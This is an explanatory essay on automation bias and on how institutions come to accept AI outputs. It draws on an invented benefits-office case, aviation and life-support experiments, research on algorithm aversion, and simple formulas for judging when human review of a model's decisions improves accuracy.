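# Automation bias and the institutional acceptance of AI outputs

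## What do automation bias and the legitimation of AI outputs mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other information. Psychologists studying airline pilots were using the term by the mid-1990s, and researchers have since applied it to doctors, soldiers and people who write with chatbots. Legitimation is the process by which an output comes to be accepted as a proper basis for a decision, whether or not it deserves to be. A ministry or hospital legitimates a model's results when it tests the model, certifies it and has staff sign the results. Automation bias concerns a person's judgement and legitimation concerns an institution's procedures, so either can occur without the other.

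An invented case involves both automation bias and the legitimation of AI outputs. A benefits officer opens a claim for housing support and sees a "high risk" banner, because the agency's model has scored the claim as likely to contain fraud or serious error. The claimant sent in payslips from two companies for the same month, which raises the score. In a letter on file, the employer explains that the firm changed its name halfway through the month. The officer knows that the agency tested and approved the model last year, and she has forty more files to get through, so she signs the refusal without opening the letter.

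Before the model reached her screen, the agency put it through validation, which means testing a model's outputs against a chosen standard to judge whether it is fit for a stated use. Analysts ran it on 10,000 old claims and compared its flags with investigators' original conclusions. Those conclusions served as the ground truth, the labels that testers treat as correct even though some may be wrong. If an investigator wrongly found fraud in 2019, the test counts the model as correct when it repeats the mistake. To choose between vendors, the agency had also used a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. It skipped external validation, which would have tested the model on claims from a place, period or population that its developers had not used to build it. It also did not check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers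 say it measures. The old labels may partly reflect paperwork that investigators found hard to follow rather than fraud.

A sign-off is the recorded act by which a person or body approves a system or one of its outputs. The agency's director signed off on the model, and the officer signed off on the refusal. Such approval helps give the model epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose statements people accept as a reason to believe something, as they do with dictionaries and most doctors. If the officer had read the letter and paid the claim, that would have been an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Because she could have done so, the agency can tell the public that it has human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can monitor, question and overrule a system.

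### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, described the concern behind the research. Airlines and regulators had automated the cockpit to reduce human error, but the new aids might be creating errors of a different type. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) defined automation bias as errors people make when they rely on automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The evidence at that point came from pilots' own reports, flight simulations and laboratory tasks with students.

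In their summary, they first equate the bias with the errors, then in the next sentence describe the errors as something that can result from a tendency. If the bias consists of errors, the benefits officer shows none on days when the model happens to be right, whereas if it is a tendency, she shows it every time she signs a flag unread, even when the refusal is correct because the model was right. The second definition is more useful to an institution, which needs to know how its staff work before the model fails.

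The errors come in two types. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, or without checking. For example, a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a letter goes out with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker accepts both words. If the flagged claim was sound, the officer made a commission error by refusing it. She would make an omission error if she accepted a forged tenancy agreement because the file had no warning banner. The agency is much more likely to hear about the commission error, because claimants can appeal a refusal but won't appeal a payment.

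Automation complacency means monitoring a process less carefully because an automated system is handling it. For example, an officer might half-watch a dashboard of automatically paid claims while she works through her own files. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

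Over-reliance means following a system more often than the information available to the decision-maker justifies. Following a system is often sensible, so a high rate of agreement between staff and model does not prove bias. People can also rely on a system too little. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) discusses automation bias alongside algorithm aversion, in which people discount algorithmic advice after seeing a small number of errors.

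How the officer treated the letter affects what she did wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the bias weak when a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong when she has considered that evidence and follows the system anyway. Leaving the letter unopened is the weak form, which they compare to negligence. If she had read the letter, found it convincing and still refused the claim because she assumed the model must be right, that would be the strong form. They describe this as epistemic deference, meaning that she treats the system's judgement as more credible than her own simply because of its source.

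They also count evidence as accessible only if the person could recognise it as contradictory, given proper effort and the expertise her role calls for. If workload or poor design puts the evidence out of practical reach, the mistake is not automation bias. For example, if the agency allows ninety seconds per file and stores letters in a separate archive, the fault lies with whoever arranged the work. This seems right, though it makes the bias hard to identify from a distance, because an auditor who has only the signed refusal cannot tell what the person could feasibly have checked.

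### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of the officer's predicament more than a decade before the pilot studies. She wrote about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation, which people do badly.

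Bainbridge's argument starts from experiments on vigilance. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to detect rare faults, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. The traditional remedy was to make operators log the readings, but she noted that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

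Bainbridge thought another difficulty more serious. The plant has installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The computer decides faster, takes in more dimensions and applies more exact criteria, so no human can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, but if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator's skill also decays from lack of practice, and she suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

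The paper is an argument with little data of its own, and only some of it applies to office work. The half-hour limit is for watching a quiet display, whereas the benefits officer has a stream of files that each need a decision. The remark about logs applies almost unchanged, since a person can sign a file without thinking as easily as write down a column of readings. The point about the impossible task applies in part. The officer cannot recompute the risk score, and would probably do it worse than the model if she tried, but she has the employer's letter, which the model never processed. A human reviewer is most likely to add something by using information the model lacked, and no one can tell from her signature alone whether she did.

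### Legitimacy as a fact and as a norm

Calling an output legitimate can mean that people accept it or that they have good reason to. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay in political theory, separates the question of why people put up with power from the question of whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry traces the first, descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants hold certain beliefs about it. Weber had states in mind, but the distinction applies reasonably well to a risk flag. If officers, managers and claimants all treat the flag as a ground for refusal, it is legitimate in the descriptive sense, whether or not they should treat it that way.

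For the agency, good reason has to include evidence that the flags are reliable for the claims now coming in, but a public body needs more than that. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reason-giving, public participation and review as first-order requirements alongside accuracy. On that view, a refusal based on a correct prediction can still lack legitimacy in the normative sense if the claimant never learned why the agency refused her and had no way to contest the decision.

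*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) uses the term "institutional advantage" for cases in which an institution's standing takes the place of grounds for belief and nobody notices. This can happen to the officer, who accepts the flag because the agency approved the model. If the agency approved it because the vendor was well known, her confidence rests on the vendor's reputation, although to her it seems to rest on a test. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such cases. Institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and AI is reducing the effort needed to produce plausible work faster than the effort needed to check it. This argument does not establish how often institutions go wrong as a result.

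Even if the model's standing is deserved, there is still a dispute over how the officer should use its output. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that users should count the output of a demonstrably superior system as one reason among others, rather than let it replace their own reasons. The officer would then still consider the employer's letter, even against a very good model, whereas under replacement the letter would no longer count once the model had given its score. Lange argues that his approach preserves users' expertise and gives human oversight an epistemic purpose. A defender of replacement would answer that people who weigh a strong model against their own impressions may be less accurate than the model alone, though whether they are is an empirical question.

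### Apart and together

Automation bias can occur outside institutions. If a tenant asks a free chatbot whether her landlord may keep the deposit and acts on the answer without checking her contract, she is showing automation bias, even though nobody has validated or signed off on the answer.

Legitimation can also lead people without automation bias to defer to AI outputs. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment tools because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions, even though they did not think the tools especially reliable at predicting behaviour. The same article describes American physicians who face being flagged as overprescribers, with possible consequences for their licences, when they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk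 from prescription drugs. Both groups have correctly judged the risk of disagreeing with the software rather than overestimated its reliability, so training them to be more sceptical of it would not address the problem.

In the benefits office, the two processes reinforce each other. Approval makes checking seem less necessary, because reading the letter looks like repeating work the experts did when they tested the model. Jovchevski and colleagues list a system's reputation for reliability among the sources of overtrust, along with institutional norms that discourage challenges. Approval may also shift responsibility, since an officer who believes the director has already answered for the model has less reason to feel accountable herself. Mosier and colleagues reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made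 fewer errors. Because this finding compares participants by how accountable they said they felt, it does not establish that accountability caused the difference.

Her unchecked acceptance then enters the record as agreement. Suppose officers who read a file properly would reject one flag in five. If they read every file, recorded agreement with the model is 80 per cent. If they read one file in ten, picked at random, and sign the rest, it is 98 per cent. In general, if officers check a share *c* of the flags and would reject a share *d* of those they check, recorded agreement is 1 − *cd*, which rises as they check less. A manager who sees 98 per cent may well take it as confirmation that the model works, renew the approval and mention the figure to new staff. The figure would be the same if officers read every file and the model was wrong one time in fifty. The agency needs a separate measure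 of checking, such as whether anyone opened the letter, to tell these situations apart. The loop is an inference from its parts, and how often it runs its full course in real agencies is an empirical question.

### The evidence as of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the January 2025 edition. Older research in aviation and monitoring had found both omission and commission errors with automated systems that did not use AI. Newer studies report automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the degree of accountability. The report highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation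 work with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotation is very different from refusing someone's rent support, but the finding about effort is consistent with the example of the officer with forty files left.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have limited access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and that few studies follow users over long periods. Some researchers argue that weakened decision-making skills could erode institutional accountability over time, but the report classes such wider effects as highly speculative. Its chapter on risk management describes a problem for institutions called the "evaluation gap", in which tests done before a general-purpose model is deployed often fail to predict how it behaves in real use.

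## Why do people follow automated advice when it is wrong?

The benefits officer might have left the employer's letter unopened even without the computer's score, since people also overlook things in unscored files. To test whether an aid causes such lapses, an experimenter has to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups miss. In an experiment of this kind that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights.

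### The aid that stayed silent

Each student sat alone at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting target circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task never paused and took most of the student's attention. A second quarter showed a map, and the student had to press a button each time the aircraft passed a red or blue triangle. A third quarter showed four gauges. When a gauge moved into a red zone, the student had to press its button, or a reset button if three went red together. A neglected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

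Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which used the remaining quarter of the display to announce events and recommend a response. The experimenter told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The other half had only the instruments.

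Both groups had the same information during the six silent events, but students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even a press of the wrong button, so a missed event was one the student did not react to at all. Students with the aid made more errors when it gave a wrong directive, following 3.92 of the six on average. Of the 39 students, one followed none of the wrong directives and nine followed all six.

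Across all 100 events in the experiment, the students with the automated aid gave 88.67 correct responses on average, and the students without it gave 83.68. Accounts of the experiment often leave out this overall result. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) summarised the results as showing that participants without automation out-performed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid, which is true of the events the aid got wrong.

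The scores also allow a rough estimate of the aid's benefit and harm. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the aid gave 83.03 correct responses against 71.85 for the others, a gain of about 11. Their overall lead was only 5, so they must have given about 6 fewer correct responses on the remaining 12 events. The aid therefore added roughly 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed roughly 0.52 for each one it got wrong. At those rates, it would stop improving overall scores once it failed on about one event in five. The estimate is crude, because Skitka scored the silent events more generously than the rest, and people would probably check more if an aid failed that often. An organisation could still have good reason to install this aid, even though it leads staff to make errors they would not otherwise make.

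Excessive trust in the aid does not explain the errors very well. The aid announced 94 per cent of events and 94 per cent of its directives were correct, but students afterwards estimated both figures at about 82 per cent. As a group, they underestimated the aid, yet still made errors by relying on it. Among individuals, those who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued a wrong directive made fewer errors of both types, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. These correlations suggest a modest benefit from distrust, although Skitka describes the relationship the other way round in her text. They do not establish causation, because a student who caught more of the aid's mistakes would also have had reason to rate it lower.

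The participants were students who had done two five-minute practice runs, but professional pilots have also followed wrong automated advice. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports a flight-simulator test in which pilots had to decide which of two engines was worse damaged while the automated indications pointed to one and the traditional instruments to the other. An electronic checklist misled 75 per cent of the pilots who used it, and a paper checklist misled 25 per cent. The paper checklist result suggests that a confusing emergency produces some wrong shutdowns even without automation. The electronic checklist accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points.

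### Failing to check, or checking and dismissing

A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked at them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by turning the engine fire into a written problem. She asked 70 students to imagine that the computer recommended shutting down engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. After confirming that each student understood the conflict, she presented 18 versions that varied how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was.

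She scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whichever it was. The average was −0.01 in a version about a car with a possible engine fault and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. The students as a group did not prefer the computer, but not all of them were impartial. In the aircraft version, they fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiment had followed wrong directives because they did not check the instruments, and that they would have given the instruments due weight if they had checked them.

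Participants in the car and reactor versions also preferred acting to doing nothing. In the reactor problem, students favoured the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). In the flight experiment, the wrong directives usually called for a button press when the gauges implied that none was needed. Some of the 3.92 errors may therefore reflect an urge to act, which a wrong instruction from a human colleague might also have triggered.

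Skitka's evidence does not fully support her conclusion. Her written problems stated the gauge reading in a sentence and made sure the student had taken it in. The results show that people can weigh contradictory evidence once they have taken it in, but not whether looking at a gauge is enough for them to do so.

### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people looked at while diagnosing faults. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. For 42 of the students, an automated aid also displayed a diagnosis, which they could verify by opening tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each reading stayed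 hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the experimenters could log what each person opened and for how long.

The experimenters had told the students to check every diagnosis, and they mostly did, opening 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

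Skitka's account explains only some of these errors. According to the log, seven of the eighteen students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped checks, but the other eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and ordered the wrong repair anyway. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something that they are looking straight at. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and were still wrong about which mode it was in.

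The timing is suggestive, but a student who understood the contradiction and dismissed it at once would also have kept to the usual pace. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. This let them distinguish students who had opened every reading without taking in what it showed from those who had understood the contradiction but discounted it. The results suggested that commission errors arose in both ways, as well as from the familiar problem of incomplete checking.

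The benefits officer could leave the letter closed, read it and knowingly overrule it, or open it, scroll to the end and sign the refusal without noticing that the firm had changed its name. Skitka's evidence fits the first case, and her written problems suggest that the second is uncommon. The third is a problem for an agency that tries to measure checking by logging whether officers open their documents, since such a log would have recorded eleven of the eighteen students who missed the aid's mistake as careful. Earlier behavior would not have identified the eighteen either, because they spent about as long on each reading as the other students while the aid was still right.

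### Effort, superiority and responsibility

Researchers usually offer three reasons why people rely on an aid in this way, and the experiments support each of them to some degree.

One explanation is that people avoid mental effort when there is an easier way to get an answer. Students in the life-support study made 97.6 per cent of the required checks for faults that needed only two readings, but 91.1 per cent for faults that also required them to intervene in the system. The drop was largest among students whose aid would carry out the repair itself, and they tended to skip the interventions. Students also learned to stop opening readings that were useful but not necessary. That looks more like efficiency than laziness, because it saved time without weakening the check. Avoiding effort cannot explain the eleven students who made all the required checks and gained nothing from them.

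Another proposed cause is that people believe the machine has better information than they do, or analyzes it better. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid helped them respond more accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). They were right that the aid generally helped, since it did raise scores, but they had no way of telling when it would not. This explanation also fits poorly with the results from the written problems, where people showed no special deference to a computer once they knew how reliable it was.

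People may also treat the aid as a colleague whose job is to keep watch. Social psychologists have found that people put in less effort when they share a task with a group, and Skitka asked whether students had used the aid to off-load responsibility. Agreement correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.66 with commission errors, the strongest relationship she found. But she asked only after the flights, and students who had just followed several bad directives may have said they off-loaded responsibility because it was a comfortable explanation. If the relationship is causal, it supports the worry that a director's sign-off makes officers feel less accountable.

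How much the aid does for its user may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which aids improved pilots' decisions about in-flight icing when the information was accurate and worsened them when it was not. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only identified where the ice was. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students accepted the wrong diagnosis at similar rates whether the aid only gave the diagnosis (42.9 per cent), added a list of actions (50 per cent) or offered to carry them out (35.7 per cent). With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

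### How attention drifts

Parasuraman and Manzey combine these ideas in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Their model is a loop, and it explains the errors mainly by where people direct their attention.

A person's initial readiness to rely on the aid depends on their own attitudes and on the aid's record. Other work, such as a joystick task or forty files to finish, then competes for attention, so the person shifts some attention from checking the aid to the tasks the aid doesn't do. They may open fewer readings, or open them all but take in less. As long as the aid is right, this saves time and does no harm, so the person trusts the aid more and checks it a little less. Eventually the aid fails, and the person makes an omission or a commission error.

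When people notice a failure, they trust the system less and start checking more again. Manzey and colleagues expected this effect to be much stronger than the slow growth of trust, and in their second experiment failures did affect people more than a run of good advice. But people have to notice a failure before they can learn from it, and the less they check, the fewer they notice. Suppose a model is wrong on one file in 20, and proper checking always reveals the mistake. An officer who checks every file finds a mistake about once in 20 files. If she checks only one file in ten, picked at random, she finds a mistake about once in 200 files, so she sees a tenth as many mistakes even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

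The loop would also explain why experience offers so little protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. When people practice with a reliable aid, checking it usually turns out to be unnecessary.

The model is easy to illustrate but hard to refute, because it allows trust to rise or fall, and attention to fail before or during a reading, and so can accommodate most results after the fact. One of its more definite predictions was only partly supported in the first life-support experiment. Over two hours of correct diagnoses by the aid, students opened fewer of the optional readings but kept opening the necessary ones at the same rate. Whether an officer should check every file when the model is reliable is a separate question, since some reduction in monitoring may be rational.

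### When people reject the machine

Another line of research finds people too reluctant to use algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In one task, the forecasts were of how well business students had done on their course. Participants who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than the human. People seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's.

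Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people revised their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants made a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could change their answer. Everyone received the same advice, whichever source they believed it came from. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on it less than lay people did.

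Much of the disagreement comes from what participants had seen and what they were comparing. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched a model err, whereas Logg and colleagues gave no feedback that would have exposed a mistake. People also prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's more readily than to their own. The kind of task probably matters too. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, until the players learned that they were dealing with a bot. The bots lost this advantage without players having to see them make a mistake. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine may therefore make them more receptive to advice when they estimate a stranger's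 weight, but less cooperative when a task depends on mutual trust.

Both results are consistent with the flight experiment. Participants in the forecasting studies deliberately chose whose judgement to use and had little else to do. Skitka's students were busy operating a joystick. They rated the aid lower than it deserved when asked about it, but followed it while they were busy. Likewise, the benefits officer could say in a staff survey that she doesn't trust the risk score, then sign forty refusals based on it. A survey that finds widespread scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that staff are checking its output.

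People also have to see an algorithm's errors to become averse to it. An officer who wrongly refuses a claim on a model's advice may hear nothing for months, and the appeal may go to someone else. She has little chance to develop the distrust that Dietvorst and colleagues observed, however often the model is wrong.

### What fluent language models add

The monitoring aid in the flight experiment displayed a short directive beside the instruments that could show it was wrong. A language model can supply a conclusion and explain it in prose that reads like a competent colleague's. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports that people apply social expectations such as politeness to computers even when they know they are dealing with one. Its review of studies of chatbots and other assistants also finds that human-like design affects how competent a system seems and how much people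 trust it. Designers use cues such as conversational language and first-person phrasing, which can be present whether or not the answer is correct.

A language model can also leave the user relying on its summary instead of the evidence itself. If the officer asks a model to summarise the claimant's file and the summary omits the change of company name, she may feel that she has checked the case because she has read something about it. The gauges in Skitka's experiment were independent of the aid, so a student who looked at them could catch its mistakes. A summary and a recommendation from the same model may share an error, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

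In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school named the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which someone "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own", according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. This differs from the older findings because the person would regard the conclusion as her own, whereas Skitka's students knew that a directive came from the aid and could say afterwards that they had off-loaded responsibility to it. If a manager asked the officer why she refused the claim, she would offer the model's reasons in good faith, and the manager would have trouble telling them from reasons she had worked out herself.

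This definition is clear enough, but it is hard to apply from the outside. Someone who accepts an answer because she has good reason to think the model is reliable on that subject behaves much like someone who has stopped thinking. Telling them apart requires the design Skitka used, in which an unaided group faces the same questions and some of the answers supplied to the aided group are wrong. If people with the model do worse than unaided people on the questions the model gets wrong, the model has displaced judgement they would otherwise have exercised. Even then, a short experiment with puzzles would not establish how a caseworker behaves in her third year with the same software.

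The quantity of output may matter as much as its fluency. A Straits Times column describes an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue and weaker decision-making. It also mentions that Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If the number of changes grows faster than the number of senior engineers, each change gets less of a reviewer's attention.

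## How can over-reliance be told apart from sensible reliance?

An officer who leaves most files unread may be neglecting her job, or she may have learned that the model is nearly always right and her time is better spent elsewhere. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machinery, objected that researchers often called behaviour complacent without ruling out the second possibility. If a system rarely fails, checking it rarely can be the best policy, though someone who follows it will still miss a few failures. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that she checked less often.

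Moray also disliked the blame implied by the word "complacency". He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. Their passage is reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, which also describes how British rail investigators classified accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 per cent of them. That figure does not show whether the workers were careless, because nobody counted the crews who behaved the same way and had no accident or near miss.

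A simple standard is that an output is worth checking when *pqL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check reveals the mistake, *L* the harm the mistake would do and *c* the effort of checking. Suppose the model is wrong on one file in 20, reading the file reveals four mistakes in five, and reading takes five minutes. The officer then reads 25 files, which takes about two hours, for each mistake she catches. Most people would think that a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a wrongful refusal of rent support. If the model is wrong on one file in 1,000, catching each mistake takes about 104 hours, and she could probably help claimants more by doing something else.

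*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard of this type for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. In earlier experimental data, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than the model's optimum, which gives some support to the charge of complacency. But the model also implies that the best pattern of monitoring is the same however reliable the automation is, which is hard to reconcile with Moray's premise. Whether the participants count as complacent also depends heavily on which penalties the modeller includes.

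### When a second opinion helps

Checking also has a cost that the inequality above leaves out, because a reviewer who reads a file may overturn a decision that was right. Take a yes-or-no decision and let *a* be the model's accuracy. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of its wrong outputs and a share *w* of its right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. The accuracy of the model and reviewer together is

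*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *aw*, which rearranges to

*d*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose the model has recommended refusing 1,000 claims and 900 of the refusals are right, so that *a* = 0.90. To improve on the model's accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong refusal as a right one. If she overrides 40 per cent of the wrong refusals and 5 per cent of the right ones, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. Accuracy falls to 89.5 per cent, slightly worse than the model alone. If she overrides only 3 per cent of the right refusals, she introduces 27 errors and accuracy rises to 91.3 per cent, better than the model alone.

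The requirement gets harder to meet as the model improves. The share of mistakes a reviewer catches, divided by the share of right decisions she spoils, has to exceed 19 when the model is 95 per cent accurate and 99 when it is 99 per cent accurate. At 99 per cent, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of mistakes can spoil only about four in every 1,000 right decisions before she does more harm than good. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's model can therefore worsen those of a more accurate one, even if she is just as good at her job.

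The value of 0.40 for *d* is realistic for at least one setting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time when it had no written explanation and 37.7 per cent when it had one. Chance could easily produce this difference.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is doubtful in a benefits office. A tenant may lose her home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful payment costs the agency some money. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the required ratio drops from nine to three, because the reviewer prevents wrongful refusals while causing some wrongful payments. The officer who spoils 45 files while correcting 40 has a ratio of eight, so her review does more good than harm. Her salary and the delay to claimants would reduce that benefit, as would the chance, in decisions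 with more than two possible answers, that she replaces one wrong answer with another.

### What an override rate can establish

The two officers override 8.5 and 6.7 per cent of the refusals, but nobody could tell from those rates that only the second officer improves on the model's accuracy. A third officer who overrode 67 files in 1,000 at random would have the same override rate as the second, but accuracy would fall to about 84.6 per cent. A low override rate therefore does not prove either rubber-stamping or sound judgement, and a high one is equally ambiguous, since staff may be catching errors or introducing them.

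The agency could check whether an officer's review is useful by reinvestigating a sample of the overrides. Review is useful exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The first officer falls short, with 40 of 85 right (47 per cent), while the second meets the condition, with 40 of 67 (60 per cent). For this test, the agency needs no information about the files on which the officers accepted the AI's output.

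To find out how many mistakes the officers miss, the agency also has to reinvestigate some accepted refusals. The first officer accepts 915, of which 60 are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would turn up six or seven wrong refusals. The investigators should not see the model's score or the officer's decision, or they may defer to them too. The agency could also insert outputs known to be wrong and count how many of them people catch, as Skitka did in her flight experiment. If it did this with live claims, it would have to intercept the resulting letters before they went out.

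Even this would not show what the officer would have decided on her own. When she accepts a mistaken refusal, the model may have misled her, or she might have refused the claim anyway. Experimenters therefore often ask people for a judgement before giving them the advice. The table adds such a judgement for the first officer and assumes that she never changes her mind when she and the model agree.

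| Model's refusal | Officer's first view | Files | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Refuse | 720 | Refuses 720 |
| Right | Pay | 180 | Refuses 135, pays 45 |
| Wrong | Pay | 60 | Pays 40, refuses 20 |
| Wrong | Refuse | 40 | Refuses 40 |

She would have been right on 780 files without the model and is right on 895 with it. The model alone is right on 900. She follows 60 wrong refusals, but in 40 of them she had already made the same mistake herself.

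### Measures of reliance

The narrowest measure counts correct judgements that people abandon after wrong advice, which medical researchers call accepted negative consultations. The officer in the table has 20. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7 per cent among pathology experts and cites earlier medical studies that found 6 to 11 per cent. The measure excludes errors people would have made anyway, but the rate depends on the denominator. The officer's 20 reversals are 2 per cent of all her decisions, or a third of the 60 where the model was wrong and she had first been right. If the model's error rate halved and she behaved as before, the first figure would halve and the second would stay the same. People also reverse some judgements because they are inconsistent, so a careful study needs a group that judges each case twice without advice.

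For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and her first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the officer thinks a claimant was overpaid by £400, the model gives £1,000 and she settles on £700, the weight is 300/600, or 0.5. It would be zero if she had ignored the advice and one if she had adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues explain that the value is negative when a person moves away from the advice and undefined when her first estimate already matches it. Researchers often clip values to between zero and one, which can hide the size of the effect. An alternative formula divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between zero and one,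 but it ignores direction. An officer who reacted against the model by lowering her estimate from £400 to £100 would score 0.25, as if she had relied on it a little.

People move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, whereas 50 per cent would generally be rational for well-intentioned, independent advice. The 50 per cent figure also requires the adviser to be as accurate as the person. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

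σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₐ),

where σₚ and σₐ are the typical sizes of the person's and the adviser's errors. When the model's errors are half the size of the officer's, she should move 80 per cent of the way. A high weight of advice is therefore not a sign of over-reliance until someone has measured how accurate both of them are.

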